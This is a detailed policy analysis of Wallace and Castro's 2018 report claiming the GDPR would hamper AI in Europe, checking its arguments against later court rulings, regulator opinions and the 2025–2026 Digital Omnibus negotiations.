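# Nick Wallace and Daniel Castro's case that the GDPR would hamper AI in Europe

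## The 2018 report and the law it criticised

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. On 27 March 2018, two months before that date, a think tank called the Center for Data Innovation published *The Impact of the EU’s New Data Protection Regulation on AI*. In it, Wallace and Castro (2018) predicted that the GDPR would slow the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe, put European firms at a disadvantage against rivals in North America and Asia, and do little for consumers in return. They wanted the EU to start amending the law immediately.

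### The GDPR in outline

The GDPR covers almost anything an organisation can do with information about people. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The European Commission's *Data protection explained* lists a home address, an IP address and a cookie ID as examples. A company's registration number does not count. Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting and shredding such data.

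Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions. In the Commission's example, a brewery hires a payroll company to pay its staff. The brewery is the controller, and the payroll company, which runs the software and stores the records, is the processor.

Article 3 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) binds every organisation established in the EU, wherever its computers are. It also binds organisations elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Each use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, which Article 6 lists:

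- the person's consent
- a contract with the person that makes the processing necessary
- a legal obligation on the controller
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest or under official authority
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests or rights override them

Wallace and Castro expected most commercial AI to rely on consent or contract as its legal basis, and this assumption shapes much of what they wrote about reusing data. Even when controllers hold data lawfully, the GDPR limits what they may do with it and gives people rights such as access, erasure and objection.

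National data protection authorities enforce the law. Until May 2018 they issued joint guidance through the Article 29 Working Party, which the European Data Protection Board then replaced. That guidance is not binding, and neither are the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and help judges interpret them. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, has the final say. The law did not yet apply in March 2018, so Wallace and Castro had to guess how regulators and judges would read it and how companies would respond.

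### The authors and the Center

Nick Wallace, the report's lead author, was a Brussels-based senior policy analyst at the Center. Daniel Castro directed the Center and was a vice president of its parent, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. According to the biographies published with the report, Wallace had previously analysed government technology for the consultancy Ovum, and Castro had audited information security at the US Government Accountability Office.

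ITIF is a nonprofit that calls itself nonpartisan. The Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* says the Center seeks public policies "designed to maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation" and is backed by corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic among those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. This recent list does not show who paid for the Center's work in 2018. Still, several of these companies have an obvious interest in looser rules on data, which is a good reason to check the report's premises without assuming they are false.

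Wallace had made part of the case a year earlier in *EU's Right to Explanation* (2017). He assumed that the GDPR would let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision, and objected that developers often cannot supply one. One example was SearchInk, a tool that predicts from pen strokes whether a handwritten name is male or female, though its makers do not know why it makes the predictions it does. He also cited penicillin, which doctors prescribed for decades before scientists understood why it was so effective. Wallace concluded that regulators should monitor what algorithms do over time and correct any bias they find, and that the law should require explanations based on the decision at stake, regardless of whether a person or a machine makes it.

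The penicillin comparison works best where someone can check the result. A doctor can see whether an infection clears up, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Wallace and Castro partly allowed for this in the 2018 report, where they wrote that the importance of an explanation depends in part on whether anyone can test the algorithm's conclusion. The article's legal premise was also in doubt. In *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi cited the article as an example of the claim that the GDPR mandates a right to explanation, and argued that the law grants something narrower. By 2018 Wallace and Castro described the extent of the right as contested.

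### The argument

Wallace and Castro argue that AI needs data, often in large amounts, and that it saves money by automating work that people do more slowly and at greater cost. A law that restricts the use of data, or puts a person back into an automated process, therefore weakens the case for using AI. They accept that many uses of AI involve no personal data, but nearly every company holds some, if only for payroll.

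Wallace and Castro sorted the GDPR's burdens on AI into higher costs, practical limitations and legal hazards. Paying a qualified employee to review a loan decision is a cost. Giving up a more accurate model because nobody can explain it to a customer is a practical limitation, and the chance of a large fine for misreading a complicated law is a legal hazard. They expected costs and hazards to stop some firms from using AI at all, and practical limitations to leave the others with less effective AI.

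The table sets the nine features of the GDPR that they criticised beside their ten recommendations.

| Feature | Predicted effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of significant automated decisions (Article 22) | Higher labour costs | Remove the right to human review |
| Right to explanation (Articles 13–15) | Less accurate algorithms | (a) Apply the same transparency and review rules to human and automated decisions; (b) accept a basic description of the algorithm and its data as "meaningful information" |
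| Right to erasure (Article 17) | Damage to AI systems that depend on the data | Let firms delete or anonymize data without impairing the algorithm for other customers |
| Limits on repurposing data (Article 6) | Less experimentation | Allow reuse without new consent, unless it poses a significant risk or transfers the data to another controller |
| Vague rules on de-identified data | Firms avoid using such data | Issue practical guidelines like those for US health data |
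| Complexity | Spending on compliance specialists | Simplify the law to focus on preventing harm to consumers |
| Regulatory risk and high fines | Firms, especially small ones, avoid AI | Make fines proportional to harm and culpability |
| "Data localization" (Chapter V) | Dearer cloud services | None among the ten |
| Data portability (Article 20) | More competition, at a cost | Let customers contribute to the cost of extreme requests |
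| No matching feature | | Have national governments use the public-interest exemptions broadly, for example for AI in public services |

Foreign companies that serve Europeans must also obey the GDPR, so the claim about competitiveness needs a reason why the law would hurt European firms more. Wallace and Castro argue that European data matter more to European firms than to companies whose main markets are elsewhere. Article 3 supports a second argument, which they do not make. The GDPR applies to a firm established in the EU even when it processes the data of customers in Brazil, but not to an American competitor with the same customers and no European establishment. Whether either effect is large is an empirical question.

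Wallace and Castro are less consistent about consumers. They write in the report's opening that the provisions limiting AI "do little" to protect them, and three pages later that the provisions "do nothing". In both places they judge the provisions by harm, and see no reason to restrict a use of data unless it injures someone. Recital 1 of the GDPR instead treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. On that view, people can legitimately complain about losing control of their data even if they have suffered no financial or other injury. Recital 4 leaves room for Wallace and Castro's argument, since it says the right is not absolute and lists the freedom to conduct a business among the rights to balance against it. Much of the dispute over the report is about whether to judge the law by harm or by rights, which figures on AI investment cannot settle.

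Wallace and Castro ran no survey and built no model of how much AI activity Europe would lose because of the GDPR. They took their figures from other sources, mostly consultancies, security companies and a professional association. For instance, they cited PwC's estimate that AI could add up to $2.5 trillion to European GDP by 2030, which doesn't measure how much of that gain the GDPR would prevent.

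Wallace and Castro were also more careful in the report than in promoting it. They grant there that regulators could interpret the vaguer provisions leniently and so avoid some of the damage. But in ITIF's press release, Castro spoke of damage that the rules "will certainly cause" and called for immediate work on "GDPR 2.0". Both knew that this was asking a lot, because the EU had taken four years to agree on the first version.

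### Data portability

Wallace and Castro include data portability in their list of nine harmful features, although they partly welcome it. Article 20 gives people the right to receive, in a machine-readable format, the data they have provided to a controller, and to pass that data to another controller. Where technically feasible, they can have the first controller send the data directly to the second. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract.

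The right to data portability is useful for AI because a start-up without data of its own can ask customers to bring theirs. The Working Party read the right as covering data that a company has observed about a person but not what it has inferred. A streaming service would have to hand over the list of films a customer has watched, but not its recommendations. Wallace and Castro thought this protected trade secrets reasonably well.

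Wallace and Castro worried about the expense of extracting very large and scattered data sets built up over many years. If enough customers asked for their data, they argued, companies might collect less of it, leaving AI developers with less to work with. They proposed that customers pay part of the cost in extreme cases, as people often do for freedom-of-information requests. Article 12 of the GDPR already lets a controller charge a reasonable fee, or refuse, when a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, though the example it gives is repetition, not size. This is among the more speculative parts of the report, because Wallace and Castro did not estimate how many people would make such requests or what an average one would cost.

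### "Data localization" and transfers abroad

Data localization normally means a rule that data must stay on servers in a particular territory. Wallace and Castro apply the term to Chapter V of the GDPR, and their summary wrongly describes the chapter as requiring companies to use data centres inside the EU. The chapter, as reproduced in *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations* by the CNPD, Luxembourg's regulator, allows transfers outside the EU, but only under certain conditions. An organisation can meet these if the European Commission has decided that the destination country protects data adequately (Article 45), if the parties have adopted safeguards such as standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules (Article 46), or if one of the exceptions for specific situations applies (Article 49).

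In the body of the report, Wallace and Castro describe the rule more accurately, as a general prohibition on data transfers with exceptions. They argue that it protects European cloud providers from competition, which makes AI more expensive. They also argue that where data is stored doesn't affect privacy, because a company answerable to European courts must follow EU law wherever it keeps the data.

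Their example later undermined that last argument. They cited the Privacy Shield, an arrangement with the United States, as proof that data could flow freely without other countries copying the GDPR. They placed it under Article 46, but it rested on a Commission adequacy decision. Wery (2020) reports in *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !* that the Court of Justice annulled the arrangement on 16 July 2020. The court had already struck down its predecessor, Safe Harbour. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the campaign group noyb attributes both rulings to US surveillance laws and the lack of judicial remedies in the United States. A company's duties to a European court do not remove that kind of risk, because it comes from the government of the country that receives the data.

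The same history supports Wallace and Castro's complaint about legal uncertainty. The Commission adopted a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, according to *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the challenge, has appealed to the Court of Justice. Then in June 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework, without cause. The European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review the arrangement. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported in November 2026 that officials on both sides considered it sound and that more than 3,700 organisations were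 taking part. A European AI company that rents American computing power can therefore transfer data lawfully, but it cannot be sure that the legal basis for doing so will last. For a cautious firm, keeping the data in Europe may well be simplest, even though Chapter V does not require it.

### The launch panel

The Center presented the report at the Press Club in Brussels on the day it came out. The speakers listed in ITIF's programme, *Can the EU Lead in AI After the Arrival of the GDPR?* (2018), were Hugues Bersini, an AI researcher at the Université Libre de Bruxelles; Richard Middleton of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe; Victoria de Posson of FTI Consulting; Corinna Schulze, who ran EU government relations for the software company SAP; and Wallace, who moderated. None of them came from a data protection authority, a consumer organisation or the Commission.

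The report had a friendly audience, at least according to the Center's own recap, which McLaughlin wrote afterwards under the same title. No panellist called for more regulation. Middleton said that lawmakers who legislate for specific uses of a technology cannot keep up with it, and that algorithms could make loan rates and insurance costs more consistent. De Posson worried that many AI start-ups did not know the rules existed.

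Schulze came closest to disagreeing. She thought the GDPR's principles were sound and its wording was open to interpretation: "To me, the law is not written in stone." She also had a different explanation for Europe's weakness in technology. American and Chinese companies have huge domestic markets to grow in, while Europe still lacked a single digital market, which she called the "eternal problem we still need to solve". Bersini wanted more collaboration across Europe, and Schulze agreed, asking member states to take a common approach to research. If they were right, Europe could have lagged in AI under almost any data protection law, and amending the GDPR would have helped European firms less than Wallace and Castro supposed.

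## Limits on reusing, collecting and erasing data

Article 5 of the GDPR contains two principles that restrict the supply of data for AI. Under purpose limitation, a controller may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected them. Under data minimization, it may not process more data than it needs for its stated purpose. A supermarket could breach purpose limitation by feeding its customers' delivery addresses into a credit-scoring model, and data minimization by demanding their dates of birth before delivering groceries.

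Wallace and Castro attacked purpose limitation at length in 2018 but never named data minimization. The Center made that argument a year later.

### Purpose limitation

Wallace and Castro argue that companies often find valuable uses for data by accident, and that a rule against repurposing blocks those uses even when they would harm nobody. They add that asking every customer for permission is expensive, and developers cannot be confident that the data from those who agree will be useful. One of their examples is a company that automates part of an existing service and adds recommendations based on each customer's past use.

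Wallace and Castro write that companies must "get each data subject's permission before doing anything new with their data". They later concede that Article 6 leaves some room for "compatible" uses, which might even let a company replace a human decision-maker with an algorithm. But they still think that adding completely new functions to an AI system would almost certainly require consent.

Article 6(4) sets out the compatibility test. The controller must consider, among other things:

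- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially if they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymization

Under Recital 50, a compatible use needs no separate legal basis, although the controller must tell people about it beforehand. The Court of Justice applied the compatibility test in *Digi* (2022), where a Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database after a technical fault. The court held that purpose limitation allows a company to copy data for testing and fixing errors if this is compatible with the original purpose, and it saw a link between fixing errors and providing the service. Keeping the copy longer than the tests required was a separate breach. Testing a new algorithm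 on existing customer data may also be compatible if the algorithm serves the original purpose. A recommendation feature is further from that purpose, and a credit score is further still.

Controllers can also rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. Wallace and Castro mention this legal basis only briefly, with fraud prevention as the example. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interests can support both developing and deploying an AI model, if the processing is necessary and passes the balancing test in Article 6. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused, in summary proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts without their consent. But having a legal basis does not by itself make a new purpose compatible with the original one. If the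 reuse fails the Article 6(4) test, the controller needs consent or a specific law that permits it.

The GDPR also treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. Recital 159 gives research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. A company studying a new diagnostic method could plausibly qualify, but one tuning its advertising system probably could not. Wallace and Castro mention the research exemption only in connection with erasure.

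The claim that new uses of data generally need fresh consent is therefore wrong. It is strongest where a company originally relied on consent, because people consent to specific purposes. Wallace and Castro also have a point about uncertainty, since a regulator may weigh the five factors differently from the company, and a breach of purpose limitation falls under the higher tier of fines.

### The Royal Free case

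The report's main example of a blocked reuse comes from the Royal Free Hospital in London. The hospital gave Google's subsidiary DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. According to Wallace and Castro, the UK regulator then "forced the hospital to seek the consent of the 1.6 million people".

The documents that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published at the time do not support this claim. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) announced that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act and asked it to establish a proper legal basis for the project and future trials, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in those trials, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an audit. It did not ask the hospital to seek consent from 1.6 million people. The hospital made these commitments in a formal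 undertaking, which is not one of the regulator's statutory powers. The report's own source, Wallace's *UK Regulations Need an Update to Make Way for Medical AI* (August 2017), doesn't support the claim either. It says that the ICO reprimanded the hospital for not directly notifying patients.

Consent mattered to the case. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the hospital argued that testing the app was "direct care", for which patients give implied consent, but the regulator rejected this. *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists among the shortcomings that no obvious legal condition removed the need for consent. It also notes that the ICO imposed no fine and let the app keep using the data while the hospital put things right. Wallace had pointed out that the health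 secretary could authorise such tests under section 251 of the National Health Service Act, which would avoid the need to notify patients individually.

Wallace and Castro predicted that the GDPR would create more cases like this one. Their prediction has some merit. Hogan Lovells observed in *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR's lens* that a public hospital could invoke legitimate interests under the old UK Act but would have more trouble doing so under the GDPR, which doesn't let public authorities use that basis when performing their tasks. The hospital would instead have to rely on its public task and meet a further condition for using health data.

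Streams is a weak example of AI because the app ran a standard NHS formula and used no machine learning. The developers had built it on synthetic data and used patient records only for safety testing, according to *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway*.

The Royal Free case is more useful as an illustration of data minimization. In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the Information Commissioner wrote that she was not persuaded the hospital needed to disclose 1.6 million records to test the app. Wallace replied that the number made no difference, since patients' data are either safe or not. That is hard to accept even if only harm matters, because a leak of 1.6 million records harms more people than a leak of a thousand.

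### Data minimization

In May 2019, Chivot and Castro extended the Center's argument to data minimization in *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR To Remain Competitive*. They argue that a company often cannot know which data will be valuable until it has studied them, and that much of the value comes from combining data sets in unplanned ways. Many machine learning systems also become more accurate with more data. Chivot and Castro contrast European firms with Chinese ones, which have access to data on hundreds of millions of internet and phone users.

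Wallace and Castro are right that the GDPR rules out collecting personal data just in case they turn out to be useful. But it sets no fixed limit on the amount, so a developer that can show its model needs ten million records may use them all. Their example is Benevolent AI, a British company whose system searches clinical trials and academic papers for new drugs. Much of that material contains no personal data about patients, and the GDPR's research provisions may help with some of the rest.

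More data does not always make a system much more accurate, either. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega and colleagues (2020) gave recommender systems less data about each user and found that average performance might not fall substantially, though some users could lose more than others. This is weak evidence about large language models, which developers train on as much text as they can get. Those developers have difficulty proving that the personal data in the text are necessary, and under Opinion 28/2024 regulators should ask whether a developer could have managed with less.

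### Erasure and trained models

Wallace and Castro claim that AI systems using unsupervised learning, which they define as improving without outside help, must "remember" all their training data to sustain the rules derived from that data. Erasing it could then make a system less accurate or break it.

This confuses stored data with what a model has learned from them. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developer can then delete the training data and the model will behave exactly as before. This is true of both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. There are exceptions, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare each new case with stored examples, so deleting an example can change their answers immediately.

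Their credit-scoring example is more careful. In it, a credit agency's AI discovers that people with a rare combination of characteristics repay their loans, although traditional models treat them as bad risks. Erasing one such person's data has little effect, but if several people have theirs erased, the agency may lose what the AI learned and go back to assessing similar applicants with the older, less accurate model.

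Wallace and Castro cite two works as evidence for this. In an experiment by Malle and three colleagues (2016), removing a single random data point had no significant effect on the model. One of the four later argued, with a policy analyst and a legal scholar, that people who request erasure may share characteristics, which would then be missing from the data. This worry is statistically sound, but the agency loses the rule only if it retrains the model without those customers, and Wallace and Castro do not estimate how many people would request erasure.

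Wallace and Castro also make the right to erasure look broader than it is. In their account, customers who gave consent can withdraw it and demand erasure at any time unless another law requires the company to keep the data. They omit Article 17's condition that the controller must have no other legal ground for the processing. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a company need not treat a model as illegal merely because someone in the training data later withdraws consent.

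A model's parameters may themselves contain personal data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered more than 600 passages of training text from the language model GPT-2, some of which included names, phone numbers and email addresses. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board declined to treat all models trained on personal data as anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could obtain personal data about people in its training set, whether by extracting it directly from the model or, intentionally or not, through queries. Regulators must judge this case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

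If a model fails that test, deleting the original files may not be enough. Retraining from scratch without the person's data is the most reliable remedy, but doing so for every request would be too expensive for a large model. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, divided the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each and combined their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Other methods edit the parameters of a finished model, with less certain results. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. The models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose,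 and 83 percent after the researchers compressed them to a lower numerical precision.

So erasure is a more serious problem for large language models than Wallace and Castro's explanation suggests. The Board also confirmed that regulators may order a developer who trained a model unlawfully to erase the data set or the model itself, if the measure is proportionate. This is the closest the law comes to the broken system they feared, but it applies only when the training was unlawful, not when a customer simply changes their mind.

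Wallace and Castro thought that anonymizing data might already satisfy the right to erasure, and the Austrian data protection authority accepted this in December 2018. They also wanted to replace the word "erasure" in the GDPR with "deletion", in the computing sense of marking storage space as free to reuse. This would be cheaper, but the data could remain recoverable indefinitely.

### De-identified data

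Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, which makes them attractive to AI developers. Wallace and Castro complain that the law is too vague about when data count as anonymous, and that commentators exaggerate how easily someone can reverse anonymisation. Their main example is *Unique in the Crowd*, a 2013 study by de Montjoye and colleagues. It analysed fifteen months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people, with locations recorded to the nearest antenna and times to the nearest hour. Wallace and Castro write on one page that three random data points are enough to distinguish 95 percent of people from everyone else, but on the next page they give the correct figure, which is four.

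Wallace and Castro rightly point out that the researchers did not name anyone. They also note that removing obvious identifiers, as the study did, would not amount to anonymization under the GDPR. But Recital 26 lists "singling out" among the means of identifying a person, so uniqueness matters legally. It also matters in practice, because someone who knows four times and places from a person's social media posts can find the matching record and see everywhere else that person went.

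Later work strengthened the case for caution. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye used a statistical model to estimate that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any data set. They did not track down real people, but *New York Times* journalists did so the same year, naming people in a file of location data from 12 million phones.

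Wallace and Castro recommended practical guidelines like those for US health data, where an organisation can either remove a fixed list of identifiers or have an expert certify that the risk is very small. This is sensible, but it would not have helped with the phone records. The American list includes most locations more precise than a state and all dates more precise than a year, so a company following it would have to remove almost everything that made the records useful.

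European law on pseudonymized data remained unsettled until September 2025, when the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive the data. The court held that pseudonymized data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But it judged the duty to inform from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, so the SRB had to disclose Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

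Similarly, a hospital that sends coded scans to an AI start-up still has to follow the GDPR and tell its patients about the sharing. The start-up may fall outside the law if it cannot work out who the patients are, but the re-identification research shows that this condition can be hard to meet.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission took up several of these issues in November 2025 with its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the EU's cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. The Commission expected the package to save €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The AI Act changes took effect in July 2026, but the GDPR changes are still under negotiation.

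A new Article 88c in the Commission's text would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. Another amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information is not personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. The Commission also proposed that a developer who finds sensitive data in a model could block the data from the model's outputs instead of removing them, if removal would take disproportionate effort. This comes close to what Wallace and Castro wanted on erasure, though only for sensitive data.

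The Council, which represents the member states, changed its position more than once. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that its draft of 15 April 2026 opposed Article 88c. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported that the idea had returned in the draft of 21 May. Supporters of reform were still unhappy in June, when Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that much of what remained had moved into non-binding recitals and guidance from the Board.

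The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A new Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that AI providers often rely on this basis already, although its legality has been disputed, so the article would mainly resolve that dispute. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, it added rules on pseudonymization instead and wants the Board to provide technical and legal guidance. Wallace and Castro had asked the Board's predecessor for much the same guidance. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

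Privacy campaigners object most strongly to Article 88bis. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any processing lawful "in the context of AI", including the use of decades-old data and data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. It adds that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply to all processing. noyb's word "automatically" may go too far, because the legal basis is still Article 6, which includes a balancing test. But a court might hesitate to rule against an AI company after lawmakers had singled out AI as a legitimate interest.

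Article 88bis is narrower than the 2018 recommendation on repurposing data because it covers only AI and keeps the right to object. It is broader if, as noyb reads it, it covers any personal data an AI company can obtain. Wallace and Castro would still have required consent before a company passed data to another controller, except in a merger or buyout. noyb also expects the change to help American technology giants most, because few European firms have comparable data or capital. If so, the reform would do little for the competitiveness that Wallace and Castro wanted to protect.

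The European Parliament's political camps were far apart in early October 2026, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. On 25 October, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament still had no position. It expects to adopt one in February 2027. It can start negotiating with the Council and the Commission only after that, and any of these provisions could still change.

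## Human review and explanation of automated decisions

Most of the GDPR affects AI only because AI often uses personal data. Article 22 deals with automation itself, and Wallace and Castro called it the law's most direct restriction on AI. They objected to letting people demand human review of an automated decision and to making companies explain how the system reached it.

### How Article 22 works

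Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Recital 71's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Film recommendations, which Wallace and Castro list among the services the GDPR would affect, would rarely qualify because their effects on people are minor.

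A company may still automate a significant decision if:

- the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

A company that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

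### Review as a tax on complex models

Wallace and Castro describe the right to human review as "essentially a tax on AI systems" that make calculations impractical for people to do. Their example is a bank that uses AI to decide whether to offer a loan. According to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The more sophisticated the model, the more time and expertise this takes. Wallace and Castro expected companies to respond by simplifying their models or giving up on AI.

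The cost of human review depends on how often companies have to do it. Under Article 22(3), they have to review a decision only if the customer asks, although the report's summary describes Article 22 as "requiring companies to manually review significant algorithmic decisions", which sounds like all of them. Wallace and Castro provide no figures for this, but as an invented example, suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applications a year and 5 percent of those applicants request a review. At an hour each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job.

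Reviewers can check a decision without repeating the model's calculations. If a bank has confused an applicant with someone of the same name, an employee can correct the mistake without knowing anything about machine learning. The model's complexity matters more when the data are right but the applicant objects to how the model weighed them. Wallace and Castro are right that a proper review could then be slow and expensive.

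A company can also avoid Article 22 by involving a person in every decision, which adds a cost each time. The involvement has to be real. The Working Party was discussing this point when it warned against a "token gesture", a warning that Wallace and Castro quote.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 more broadly than many companies had hoped. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

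The CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to applicants with a low score. That court had pointed out that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

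The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A company therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it automates a significant decision. This supports Wallace and Castro's view that the article is a serious restriction, though the burden includes finding an exception as well as reviewing decisions. The German court doubted that national law gave SCHUFA a valid exception, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

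It is less clear how far the ruling extends. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. If a bank treats a score as one factor among several and regularly departs from it, the score may fall outside Article 22. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the Hamburg data protection authority saw consequences beyond credit, because AI systems often help prepare decisions in much the same way. The ruling might also apply to an employer whose recruiters interview only the candidates that software ranks highly.

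### The dispute over a right to explanation

A company can explain how it makes automated decisions in general, or why it made a particular one. A lender might tell all its customers that it considers income, debts and payment history. It might also tell one customer that it refused her loan because of two missed payments and would otherwise have approved it. Scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR required this second kind of explanation.

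In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that the law would effectively let people demand an explanation of a decision about them. Recital 71 supports this, listing the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. But the recital is not binding, and Article 22 omits those words.

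Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi gave this omission great weight because the European Parliament had proposed putting an explanation requirement in the article itself. They also pointed out that companies must provide the information required by Articles 13 and 14 when they collect or obtain the data, before making any decision, so the information can only describe how the system works in general. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words.

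Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also thought Wachter and colleagues had drawn too sharp a line between systems and decisions, because someone who fully understands a predictable system and knows its input data can work out why it produced a particular result.

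Wallace and Castro took no firm side on how to read the GDPR. They feared that a court would choose the strictest reading, and they called the Working Party's guidance "useless and vague" even though they found its interpretation objectively reasonable. The Working Party wrote that companies would "not necessarily" have to disclose the full algorithm, and Wallace and Castro took this to mean that companies might sometimes have to.

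### What the court required

The Court of Justice settled the main question in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, but refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

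In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, covering both how the system works and the result it produced. However complex the system is, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

But the Court of Justice did not demand everything that Wallace and Castro feared. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year. The Court of Justice held that a complex formula, or a detailed account of every step, would not be concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if the data had been different.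 If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Wallace and Castro wanted a basic description to be enough. They and the court agree that the explanation should be simple and need not include the code, but they differ over whether it must help a particular person understand a particular result. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was roughly the kind of basic description Wallace and Castro had in mind, and an Austrian court had already ruled it inadequate in 2019. The customer could not have learned from it why a company with apparently good information about her had rated her so badly.

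### Accuracy and interpretability

Wallace and Castro's main objection to requiring explanations is that it would make AI less accurate. They call this trade-off "inherent" and say it would lead to unfair decisions, because companies would have to choose simpler models. They cite three works in support.

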